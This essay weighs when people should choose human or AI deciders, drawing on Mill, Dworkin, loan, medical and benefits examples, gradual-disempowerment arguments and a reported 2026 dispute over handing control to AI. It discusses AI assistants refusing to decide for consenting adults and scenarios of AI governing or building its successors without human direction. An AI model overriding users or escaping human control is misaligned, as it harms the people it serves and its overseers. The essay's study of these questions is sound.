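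Huq means more by "well-calibrated" than statisticians do. At a minimum, he wants a machine that doesn't rely on flawed training data and that meets common industry standards of performance. A rule that gives everyone the average would fail those standards. *A Right to a Human Decision* also builds due process, privacy and equality into the right. Huq says more work is needed to specify what those values require of a machine. Until somebody does that work, it's hard to know when a government has violated the right.

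### Lobel's automation rights

Huq denies that people have a general right to a human decision. Orly Lobel (2024), who teaches law at the University of San Diego, goes further in *Automation Rights*. She argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances she would forbid humans to intervene. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, also considers banning humans from the loop, as well as making machines the default.

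Lobel thinks lawmakers hold AI to a double standard. They ask whether it is risky, when they should ask whether it is riskier than the people doing the job now. She proposes comparing the two on six points:

- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how well anyone can explain their decisions
- how easily anyone can trace their failures
- how much they are likely to improve
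- who is liable when they go wrong

Accuracy and accountability can conflict. A model may refuse fewer good borrowers than a loan officer does and still leave a wrongly refused borrower unsure whom to sue.

Her best precedent comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots train for these conditions and then hand over the controls. She expects the law on automated driving to develop the same way. She also discusses people who are entitled to have their criminal records cleared but have to do the paperwork themselves. The legal scholar Colleen Chien has proposed that the state do this work automatically, and it's difficult to see who would prefer a slower human process.

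Coglianese also expects that calls for a right to human decisions may eventually give way to calls for a right to machine ones. Ploug and Holm's right to a fully automated diagnosis is already such a right.

### What is left to choose

A right to demand automation gives people an extra option. If Joan's bank used only loan officers, and a model would be better at judging the self-employed, she could insist on the model. Lobel also supports some voluntary uses of AI. She criticises a California law that, on her account, stops drivers from opting in to AI safety monitoring.

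A duty to deploy has the opposite effect. Once the model outperforms the officers, the bank must use it, and Joan loses her third box. She also loses her choice of capability, because the bank shouldn't offer her a worse model. If humans may not intervene, she loses the second box too, along with any review in which an officer could overturn the result.

Even then, people can still be given a choice when the options are about equally good. If officers and the model make the same number of mistakes, letting Joan pick the one she prefers doesn't reduce accuracy. Her preference may even be part of what makes a decision better for her, since some applicants want to explain themselves to a person and others strongly prefer not to.

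The case is harder when a person wants the worse option and bears the risk herself. Suppose a hospital's system misses 2 melanomas in 100 and its dermatologists, working alone, miss 8. A patient understands these figures and still wants a dermatologist to examine her mole without the system. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. She treats this as irrational, thinks current laws have probably encouraged it, and wants policymakers to help people compare the risks sensibly. She makes no exception for people who endanger only themselves.

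But a right to the best diagnosis doesn't imply a duty to accept it. People can usually decline what others owe them, and it would be strange to let this patient refuse treatment but not a more accurate examination. To justify forcing the system on her, Lobel would also have to show that the state may protect competent adults from their own informed choices. Lobel's arguments about accidents and unfairness don't show this, but they do support using the system by default and making sure the patient knows the risks of refusing it.

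The hospital may also reasonably decline to offer an examination it considers substandard. And the exception is small, since most consequential decisions, including the one on Joan's loan, put somebody else at risk.

### Better at what?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that a machine and a human would be making the same decision. They accept that humans often decide badly, but argue that automation changes what is being decided because it favours whatever people can turn into numbers.

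One of their examples is a law school that builds an algorithm to admit students who will pass the bar exam and find a well-paid job. The algorithm may predict both outcomes very well and still reject students who would pass on the second attempt, who would succeed with extra training, or who want to go into politics or do badly paid public-interest work. The school would have changed its purpose without really deciding to, even though its admissions process had become more accurate.

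Sentencing has the same problem. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but how long he should spend in prison depends partly on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the chance that he will reoffend, but it can't settle how much that chance should affect the sentence, and a judge who sees the estimate may give it too much weight. The estimate is also hard to check, because the sentence affects whether he reoffends.

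Defenders can answer that people were reducing each other to numbers long before AI. Solove and Matsumi's own example of law school rankings, which applicants crave even though schools hate them, lends this some support. Language models also weaken the claim that machines can use only tidy data, since they can read an applicant's essay. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a lender could have a model read everything Joan writes about her business and still ask it only whether she will default.

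Huq's answer is different. He already excludes moral decisions, which probably include admissions. But he counts the predictive judgments in bail and sentencing as suitable for machines, and those are hard to separate from moral ones. A machine can estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime if released on bail, but how high that risk must be before the state locks up someone it hasn't convicted is a moral question. The natural reply is that legislators should set the threshold in advance and let the machine apply it. Huq sees a benefit in this because a rule fixed beforehand protects people from an official's whims.

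In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) thinks this reply misses a deeper difficulty. Legislators may be unsure what the right goal is, even if they agree with each other and know every fact. She calls this normative uncertainty, and argues that simply picking a goal and building it into a machine is a bad way to handle it.

Suppose a legislator is 60% confident that prison sentences should only prevent crime, and 40% confident that they should also be no harsher than the offender deserves. Two years and ten years would prevent the same amount of crime by a certain shoplifter. If she builds only the more likely theory into the machine, it will rank the two sentences equally. But two years is just as good on the first theory and far better on the second, so she should clearly want the machine to choose it. Using only one theory also ignores the stakes. If ten years prevented very slightly more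 crime, the machine would choose ten, however terrible an injustice that was on the second theory.

Cox defends human judges only in part. She argues that a conscientious judge torn between legal theories will often write an opinion that doesn't reveal her actual reasoning, so the demand for explanations gives humans no advantage. Engineers have also begun to design machines that remain uncertain about their objectives and can report that uncertainty. Such a machine might avoid the shoplifter mistake if its designers included both theories and weighed them sensibly.

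Lobel's position is less vulnerable to Cox's objection than it first appears, because she speaks of machines that are better at achieving "agreed upon goals". Her duty to automate is persuasive for tasks like preventing aircraft collisions, which everybody wants, and for clearing the records of people who are already legally entitled to it. But she also lists criminal justice and child welfare as areas to automate, and there people disagree about the goals as well as how to reach them.

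Cox suggests asking how many cases one answer should cover. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate in an emergency, so somebody has to write its rule beforehand. Courts exist partly to work through hard cases, which may be a reason to decide them one at a time. In medicine, the goal can differ between patients. If one drug would probably give a patient six more months and another would let her keep working, a more accurate prediction of both outcomes would help her, but her doctor couldn't determine from it which drug is best.

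## The case for letting each person choose the degree

If a patient should choose which outcome she wants from her treatment, perhaps she should also choose whether a human or a machine decides. On this view, neither is generally entitled to make consequential decisions. The person affected chooses between them, and she may switch from a model to a human officer or the reverse.

Joan could also choose how capable the system is. She might prefer a ten-question scorecard, because she can add up the points and see that one missed payment lowered her score by 40. Her neighbour, whose accounts are a mess, might want the strongest model the bank can license, because only a very careful reading of them would show that he's solvent.

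John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this kind of choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that, in general, nobody is so fit to run a business, or "to determine how or by whom it shall be conducted", as the people with a personal interest in it. He was arguing against government interference in industry, but "by whom" also covers choosing who makes a decision.

### What Mill's principle covers

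Mill's first maxim is that people don't answer to society for conduct that concerns only their own interests. Others may only advise them, argue with them or avoid them. His second is that people do answer for conduct that damages the interests of others, and society may punish them if it needs the protection. The first maxim covers Joan's decision to let an agent invest her savings, as long as the effects on other people are small. Her loan is different because Mill calls trade a social act, and the bank's money is at stake along with her van. So Mill gives her strong grounds for choosing how much to delegate in her own affairs, but much weaker grounds for choosing how the bank decides about her.

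Mill uses an unsafe bridge to show how far others may go to protect someone. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that will certainly collapse, and there's no time to warn him, an officer may grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but might hold, the officer may only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. Choosing a weaker decider is nearly always like crossing the dangerous bridge, since nobody can say in advance that it will get this case wrong.

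The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* (1971) that Mill has two separate reasons for leaving people alone. The first is that people know their own circumstances better and care about their own interests more than officials do, so interference usually goes wrong. Dworkin thinks this creates at most a fairly weak presumption against interference. It is weaker still when a model has read three years of a person's accounts and the person hasn't. The second reason is that being able to choose is good regardless of how wise the choice is. For Mill, a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Better machines don't weaken this reason, but someone might doubt whether a life arranged by an AI agent is still one's own.

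Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that a person is autonomous when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and came to do so in an acceptable way. For delegation, this depends on whether she endorses her way of deciding when she reflects on it, and whether deception or pressure produced the endorsement. Suppose one woman lets an agent choose her pension fund because she has thought about it and would rather spend her evenings singing in a choir. Another asks her phone what to do forty times a day, wishes she didn't, and can't stop. The first woman may be fully autonomous even though she makes fewer decisions than most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that some philosophers tie freedom to particular acts and autonomy to a person's life more generally, which helps explain how she can give up many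 decisions and still govern herself.

The offer of a choice also matters to people who don't want to choose. Walker (2022), in the Journal of Medical Ethics, argues that choice can have symbolic value because it recognises a patient's equal standing as a competent member of society. Having the opportunity to choose is enough for that recognition, so a patient can listen to the explanation and ask the doctor to choose without losing any standing. The same seems true if the patient asks a machine.

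### Delegating without losing control

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that as AI improves, people will either let it decide and live better, or insist on their freedom at a significant cost. This dilemma is less stark if delegation can itself be an exercise of freedom, as it often is between people. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) counts reliance on AI among the "second-order strategies" that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit described for managing uncertainty. Others include adopting rules and taking small, reversible steps. Joan could combine delegation with a small step by giving an agent $500 to invest for three months before trusting it with the rest.

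Some researchers are more suspicious of delegation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, gives them credit for declining to make a user's important life decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, rates it as moderately concerning when a user repeatedly asks "what should I do" and gets specific instructions. These worries are reasonable for quick conversations, and *HumanAgencyBench* assumes that current models shouldn't make consequential decisions in one brief exchange. But counting requests can't show whether the singer endorses her arrangement. An assistant that refuses to choose for a competent adult who has thought it over overrides her view of how to run her life.

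A better sign of trouble is losing track of one's own decisions. In the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, the writer describes trying to list a week's decisions, including a restaurant, a vendor and the wording of an email. The writer couldn't cleanly separate those they had made from those they had only approved. The post leaves open whether this is harmful or just ordinary, useful offloading.

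Approving an AI's proposals can also give a false sense of control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. If an agent writes three investment plans and Joan picks one, she keeps her formal authority but may have lost most of her real authority. She could have more real authority if she let the agent trade freely within limits she understood and set herself.

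### Contracts nobody can leave

Mill opposed protecting people from themselves, with one famous exception. He thought the law was right to void a contract to sell oneself into slavery. Society normally leaves people alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is good for them, or at least bearable. A slave's staying isn't evidence of this, because he can't leave. The person who signs such a contract also gives up all future use of his liberty, which was the reason for respecting his choice in the first place.

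Dworkin thinks part of this argument is mistaken. He agrees that the slave's later conduct proves nothing, but says the question is whether to honour the slave's original choice, which was free and may have served his interests. Dworkin's main reason for refusing is to preserve the slave's liberty to make future choices. He concludes from the case that others may restrict a person for his own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for him.

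A modern equivalent would be a contract under which an agent makes all of someone's financial decisions for life and ignores her objections. Under the definitions in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), this would not be delegation, because delegation requires that somebody retain authority over the agent. Once nobody does, the agent counts as autonomous, even if a person originally gave it its goals.

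Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, rejects arguments like Dworkin's. Stopping someone from making a choice may leave her with more options later, but it still takes away a decision about her own life, for which she should bear the responsibility. This is a serious objection to a ban. It has less force against courts that only refuse to enforce the contract, because Joan could still follow her agent's instructions for the rest of her life and would lose only the power to force her future self to follow them.

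Mill doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A similar limit would suit AI agents well: an agent's authority could lapse after a year unless its owner renewed it.

People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves briefly. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. Joan knows that she panics when share prices fall, so she might tell her agent to wait seven days before obeying an order to sell everything. She chose the delay herself, it protects a goal she still has, and it soon ends.

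### Four conditions

Mill's and Dworkin's arguments suggest that handing over a decision remains an exercise of autonomy under four conditions:

1. The choice is informed. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because a buyer can't wish not to know that it is poisonous.
2. There is a real alternative, which she could reasonably take.
3. She can revoke the delegation quickly, and at a cost she can afford.
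4. She remains able to judge whether to revoke it.

Designers need to do some planning for revocation. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) calls for them to specify how control returns to people, what the system may do and who oversees it, rather than hide these decisions in prompts and software settings.

A person can lose the ability to judge without noticing. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* calls this "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent while keeping an illusion of competence. This dependence may affect only one part of life. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study autonomy within a particular area of skill. For example, someone could run a business with complete independence and still be unable to tell good investing from bad.

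### Joan's savings

Suppose Joan has $80,000 saved for retirement and lets an AI agent invest it without asking her. She knows what the agent charges, what it may buy and whether its maker earns commission on the purchases, and she could easily use an index fund or a human adviser instead. She can stop the agent at once by pressing a button, but getting her money back may be harder. If the agent has put half of it into a fund that charges 5% for leaving early, withdrawing that half early will cost her $2,000. She should set a limit on such charges before the agent starts investing.

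Staying able to judge the agent is much harder. Suppose it will earn an average of 4% a year, while an index fund would earn 5%. After 30 years she'd have about $259,000 instead of $346,000. But the gap between their returns varies from year to year. If it has a standard deviation of five percentage points and each year is independent, the average gap over *n* years has a standard error of 5/√*n* points. To distinguish a true one-point gap from luck, she'd need a standard error of about half a point, which takes 100 years of results.

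So Joan can't judge the agent just by watching her balance. If the gap comes from fees, she can find them in the contract today. If it comes from poor investing, she needs an independent test of the agent, or a system simple enough to check, such as one that always keeps 60% of her money in shares and 40% in bonds. Being easy to check is a good reason to choose a less capable system. With a yearly renewal, a limit on risk and a way to check the agent's investing, she could hand over every trade and still be in charge of her savings.

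### Ray's treatment

Ray is 58 and has early prostate cancer. He can have surgery or radiotherapy, or his doctors can monitor the tumour and treat it only if it grows. He finds the cancer unbearable to think about, so he wants an AI system to make all his treatment choices from now on and tell him as little as possible.

Ray can delegate only the powers he has as a patient, which are to choose among the treatments his doctors offer and to refuse any of them. If the system picks an operation that the surgeon considers foolish, she can decline, just as she could if Ray had asked for it himself. Ray can also revoke the delegation before any treatment, at least while he is competent. If the system chooses surgery and he refuses on the morning of the operation, the surgeon has to stop.

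Removing a prostate, however, is irreversible whether the system, Ray or his doctor decides on it, so the irreversibility is not an objection to delegation as such. It is still a reason to let the system adjust drug doses alone but make it ask Ray before surgery. Dworkin compares protection against dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible decisions to an insurance policy that rational people would take out.

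The weakest part of Ray's request concerns information. Mill said that a buyer of poison can't wish not to know what it is, but a frightened patient may not want to know his odds. Forcing survival rates on Ray would be cruel, and Walker's point about opportunity suggests that an offer to explain may be enough for a single decision, but it isn't enough for an open-ended delegation. After two years of hearing nothing, Ray would have no idea how well the system was serving him, so his power to dismiss it would be of little use.

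Ray could ask his sister to follow the case and tell him if something seemed wrong. She could also dismiss the system if he became too ill to do it himself, so that his delegation would remain revocable. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores AI agents as patients' advocates in planning future care, raises the question of whether such an agent should act conservatively, assertively or neutrally. Ray should decide which he wants while he is still able to.

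There may also be no right answer for the system to find. Surgery and radiotherapy carry different risks to continence and sexual function, and Ray may be unable to imagine living with either. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) argues that in transformative choices people can't know, even in principle, which option has the most expected value, and that AI can't supply the missing knowledge. Ray might still want to hand over such a choice to be free of the burden. He'd be mistaken only if he did it because he thought the system could predict what his life would be like.

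### Choosing a worse decider

The patient who wanted a dermatologist to examine her mole without AI knew that the system would miss 6 fewer melanomas in every 100. If 1 in 50 of the moles that people bring in is a melanoma, refusing the system adds 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830, to her chance of having a missed cancer.

Soft paternalists would let the hospital check that she understands this and that nobody has pressured her, but not overrule her. Joel Feinberg's version, which Arneson quotes, lets the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, while it finds out whether the conduct is voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes overrule even an informed and voluntary choice. Pope cites the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that concern for a person's good can occasionally justify restricting her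 autonomous actions.

Dworkin leans towards hard paternalism on seat belts. He imagines a driver who knows the statistics and insists that the bother of fastening a belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks this is irrational, because after a bad accident the driver would admit that fastening the belt wouldn't have been much bother. He finds it harder to call a Christian Scientist irrational for refusing a blood transfusion, since rejecting "impure substances" may matter more to her than living.

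The patient with the mole could resemble either of them. If she cares only about catching cancer and hasn't really taken in the figures, the hospital can fairly press her or ask her to sleep on it. If she wants people to look after her because that is how she wants to face illness, a lower error rate doesn't address her reason. In either case, Dworkin would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and require them to use the least restrictive alternative, here a conversation, even if it costs more.

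The right to refuse treatment also supports her. Many respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought patients should be free to reject AI even when that was unwise, and a risk of 1 in 830 is small compared with the risk of refusing a life-saving transfusion. But the right to refuse treatment only requires doctors to leave her alone, while she is also asking for a dermatologist to examine her.

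### Who supplies the human

Lawyers distinguish a liberty from a claim, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it, and a claim if someone else owes them a duty. Joan's freedom to let an agent manage her savings is a liberty, which other people can respect by doing nothing. Her third box is a claim, because it requires the bank to employ an officer. Mill makes a similar distinction near the end of his essay, where he says that questions about helping people, rather than restraining them, don't strictly belong to his subject. Someone could accept everything he says about liberty and still deny that the bank owes Joan an officer.

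The cost of each human decision depends on how many people ask for one. Suppose an officer who can judge loans without the model costs the bank $90,000 a year. If 900 applicants a year tick the third box and one officer can handle them all, each decision costs $100. If only 50 do, each decision costs $1,800, and the officer may get out of practice. The human option therefore becomes more expensive, and perhaps worse, as fewer people choose it. If the bank charges the people who use it, poorer applicants lose the choice. Mill made a similar point about taxes on alcohol, which he said amount to prohibition for anyone who can't afford the higher price.

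This is a good objection to an unlimited right to choose, but it applies to demands for machines as well. If Joan's bank has only officers and she demands a model, or has a basic model and she demands a better one, the bank has to buy it. Her right to choose should depend on whether the decision is her own or an institution's decision about her, whichever decider she prefers.

Some people have a stronger claim than Joan's. She can try another bank, as long as one still employs loan officers, but a woman applying for disability benefits has only one agency to deal with. An institution has more reason to offer an alternative itself when people have nowhere else to go. Hospitals may have a further reason to pay for one. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* treats patients' ability to choose and contest AI's role as a potential safety mechanism. If a patient's challenge exposes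 a fault in the system, later patients benefit too.

At Joan's bank, giving everyone the option would add $9 to the cost of each application, even if only 50 people used it. The other 9,950 applicants would pay for a choice they didn't want, so they have some say in whether the bank should offer it.

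## The case for deciding together

The 9,950 applicants who don't want a loan officer can't each decide whether the bank employs any. The bank makes one decision about whether to keep people who can judge a loan without the model, and that decision affects every applicant. People who want society to settle Joan's form see most automation this way, and want laws and elections to set how much is automated, much as they set speed limits. They argue that public power must be accountable to the people it binds, and that thousands of reasonable private choices can add up to an outcome nobody wanted.

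### Public power

Suppose a state agency lets people claiming disability benefits choose between a caseworker and an AI system. Maria chooses the system and gets her award within the hour. She has no complaint, but other citizens might, because the agency is spending their taxes and applying their laws. They can't tell from Maria's consent whether it is doing either properly.

The philosopher John Danaher develops this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He argues that legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand, as well as good results. Relying heavily on systems that nobody can follow makes participation and understanding harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the systems decide well. Danaher modelled the argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know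 most. Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule.

As remedies, Danaher considered keeping such systems out of government and finding ways for people to keep up with them. He expected neither to succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) sets a condition that governments could more easily meet. On his account, it isn't enough for power to serve good ends. Those who use it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. The agency therefore owes an explanation to the public as well as to Maria. She might want to know that her assessment came to 61 points and that the threshold was 60, while the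 public needs to know who chose 60, what the developers trained the system to predict, and whether the system applies the law the legislature passed.

Lazar's condition requires only that a competent citizen could check, not that every citizen does. Hardly anyone understands the present benefit rules or a caseworker's reasoning either, and journalists, auditors and opposition politicians do the checking for the rest of us. Huq's compulsory audits would partly meet the condition if the agency published the results.

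So the argument supports society's control over how far public agencies automate, but it doesn't favour human decisions over automated ones. An automated benefits system may be more legitimate than an office where forty caseworkers each apply their own version of the rules, if a legislature has debated and authorised the system and can find out how it works. The argument applies much less to Joan's savings, which are none of the public's business unless her choice affects the public.

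### A thousand delegations

Many choices like Joan's could together affect the public a great deal. In an invented town of 1,000 people, each resident can let an AI agent handle all dealings with the council, such as reading planning notices, objecting to them and chasing a broken streetlight. This saves the resident time worth $10 a month. But the councillors then hear a little less from people they might meet in the street, and have a little less reason to hold public meetings. Suppose each delegation costs every resident 5 cents a month, including the one who delegates.

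Across 1,000 residents, that makes $50, so each delegation costs the town $50 and brings in $10. The resident who delegates bears only 5 cents of the cost and comes out $9.95 ahead, whatever anyone else does. Everybody therefore has a reason to delegate. The monthly results look like this:

| Residents who delegate | Each one who delegates | Each one who doesn't | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
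| 1 | +$9.95 | −$0.05 | −$40 |
| 200 | $0 | −$10 | −$8,000 |
| 1,000 | −$40 | – | −$40,000 |

Once all 1,000 residents have delegated, each gains $10 a month but loses $50, and so is $40 worse off than at the start, even though nobody has made a mistake. Showing them the table wouldn't help, because each would still do $9.95 better by delegating. An opt-out wouldn't help either, because a resident who goes back to writing her own letters while the other 999 delegate loses $49.95 instead of $40. The residents need a rule that binds all of them, and because they are all in the same position, they should all vote for it.

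Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity. They think economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people's participation to thrive. People control these systems explicitly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because the systems depend on them. Both forms of control weaken as AI replaces people in work, decision-making, art and companionship, even if no AI plots to bring this about.

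In the town, a resident who won't delegate gives up only some convenience, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those who keep humans involved to lose out to competitors who don't. The losses also reinforce each other. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible.

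Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, has a similar fear. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) observes that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A state with autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres might not need their cooperation. People could then lose their power while still voting.

Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less. Rulers who can live on oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes, and political scientists have found that such states tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can keep serving its people even when it needs them less. Strong institutions may be enough to ensure this if a country has them before the oil money arrives.

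How soon society should act depends mostly on whether it could undo the damage. If the town's losses are reversible, it can wait until 100 people have delegated, see what happens to the council and then make a rule. If by then the council has closed its public counter and the last clerk who understood the drains has retired, going back may cost more than the town can afford. But irreversibility is the hardest part of the argument to establish in advance.

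### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which turned these questions into a public quarrel between AI companies. Mills wrote that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes Claude, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sources familiar with internal discussions told her of a consensus among some employees that humanity will hand over authority to such systems safely, and in many cases should. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for human control in many public remarks, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

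Mills also listed things that Amodei had said earlier:

- In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. He noted that this could derive from human values.
- In November 2024, he said that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans and other AI systems.
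- In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt.
- In the same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons for their defence if adversaries deployed them first.

He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans decided worse.

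Rival executives had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch".

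Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Estlund's point about experts.

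The main complaint of Anthropic's CEO was that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him distinguishing the surrender of free will "in some grand sense of global governance" from the "more prosaic idea" that AI systems will do specific tasks in a more automated way. He opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. He thinks letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some deployments to protect jobs, and limiting how autonomously AI builds more powerful AI.

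The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction fairly well, since a safety-critical system can brake a car without governing people. The economy he described, in which AI systems decide whom to reward, is harder to call a task, but he offered it as a possibility, not a plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Axios's framing uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI, as he does when he uses Claude to write code. He also criticizes the rest of the industry for opposing a handover without, in his view, having a better plan.

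The distinction is useful, though consequential decisions often fit both categories. Deciding Maria's claim is a task, but deciding every disability claim in the state, with discretion over what counts as being unable to work, is a large part of how the state governs disabled people. The agency can hand over that part of government without anyone announcing it, by automating one kind of claim at a time.

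In a lecture at Harvard in October, Ball had called the attitude behind the dispute the "silent consensus". He later adapted the lecture into an essay expressing his own views, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry largely accept that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments because they share an intuition that this is inevitable, whether or not they think it good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes hearing this view from someone building AI at a large company, who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome but that he could see no other.

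Ball rejects both the outcome and the claim that it is inevitable. He points out that if people who held this view five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is decent evidence about how fast the process moves, but it doesn't show where the process ends, and Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong.

### Who would set the limits

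On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, claimed the question for elected governments. In a statement released by the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

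- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's main concern was AI that could build its own successors without human direction. His principle puts almost no limits on Joan's form. A loan officer who has until 5 p.m. to stop a contract has some control over the bank's model. So does a regulator who can order the bank to switch the model off but never sees a loan. A government could endorse "human control" and still permit any level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale except the last.

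On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, proposed that AI companies agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limit would bind everyone, including Joan's neighbour, who wanted the strongest model his bank could license. But if only the companies agree to it, a few executives will have made the decision for society.

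The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI, because nobody voted for it. Nobody voted for the car or the internet either, and it would be strange for a democracy to require inventors to get a majority's permission. Still, Lovely's complaint gets stronger as the product gets more powerful. AI companies themselves predict that their systems could displace most workers, and we normally expect only governments to have that kind of effect on people's lives.

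Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In such assemblies, ordinary people, usually picked by lot, hear from experts and then deliberate. They have time to learn the subject, which most voters don't. However, nobody elected them, and someone who wasn't picked may ask why she should obey. Ireland dealt with this on abortion law by having an assembly of 99 citizens make a recommendation and the whole electorate decide in a 2018 referendum. A global assembly would have no global electorate to consult.

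### Deciding for those who object

Suppose the state holds a vote on whether to let an AI system decide all new benefits claims, and 60% vote yes while 40% object. Majorities already delegate decisions that bind people who object. For example, parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and borrowers who think this is undemocratic still have to pay those rates. A majority may hand over a public task in this way because the objectors took part in the vote, can campaign to reverse it, and can sue if the system breaks the law.

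Who is in the majority also matters. If most of the 60% will never claim disability benefits, they may be saving themselves money by lowering the quality of decisions on other people's claims. A fair test is whether they would accept the same arrangement for their own tax appeals.

Handing over the power to make laws is a different kind of decision. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature holds its power on trust from the people, and so can't transfer it to anyone else. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they may win the next one. If 60% vote to let an AI system write the laws from now on, there is no next vote, and the other 40% lose that reason. The vote would resemble the slavery contract that Mill argued should not be enforced, except that 40% of voters would be bound by it without having agreed to it.

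Constitutions also bind future voters, who never agreed to them, but many of the best entrenched clauses protect those voters' power to choose. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. By the same logic, a constitution could forbid any permanent transfer of lawmaking to AI. But any ban on AI in benefit claims should be an ordinary law, which the next parliament can repeal, because voters in 2050 will know far more about such systems than voters do now.

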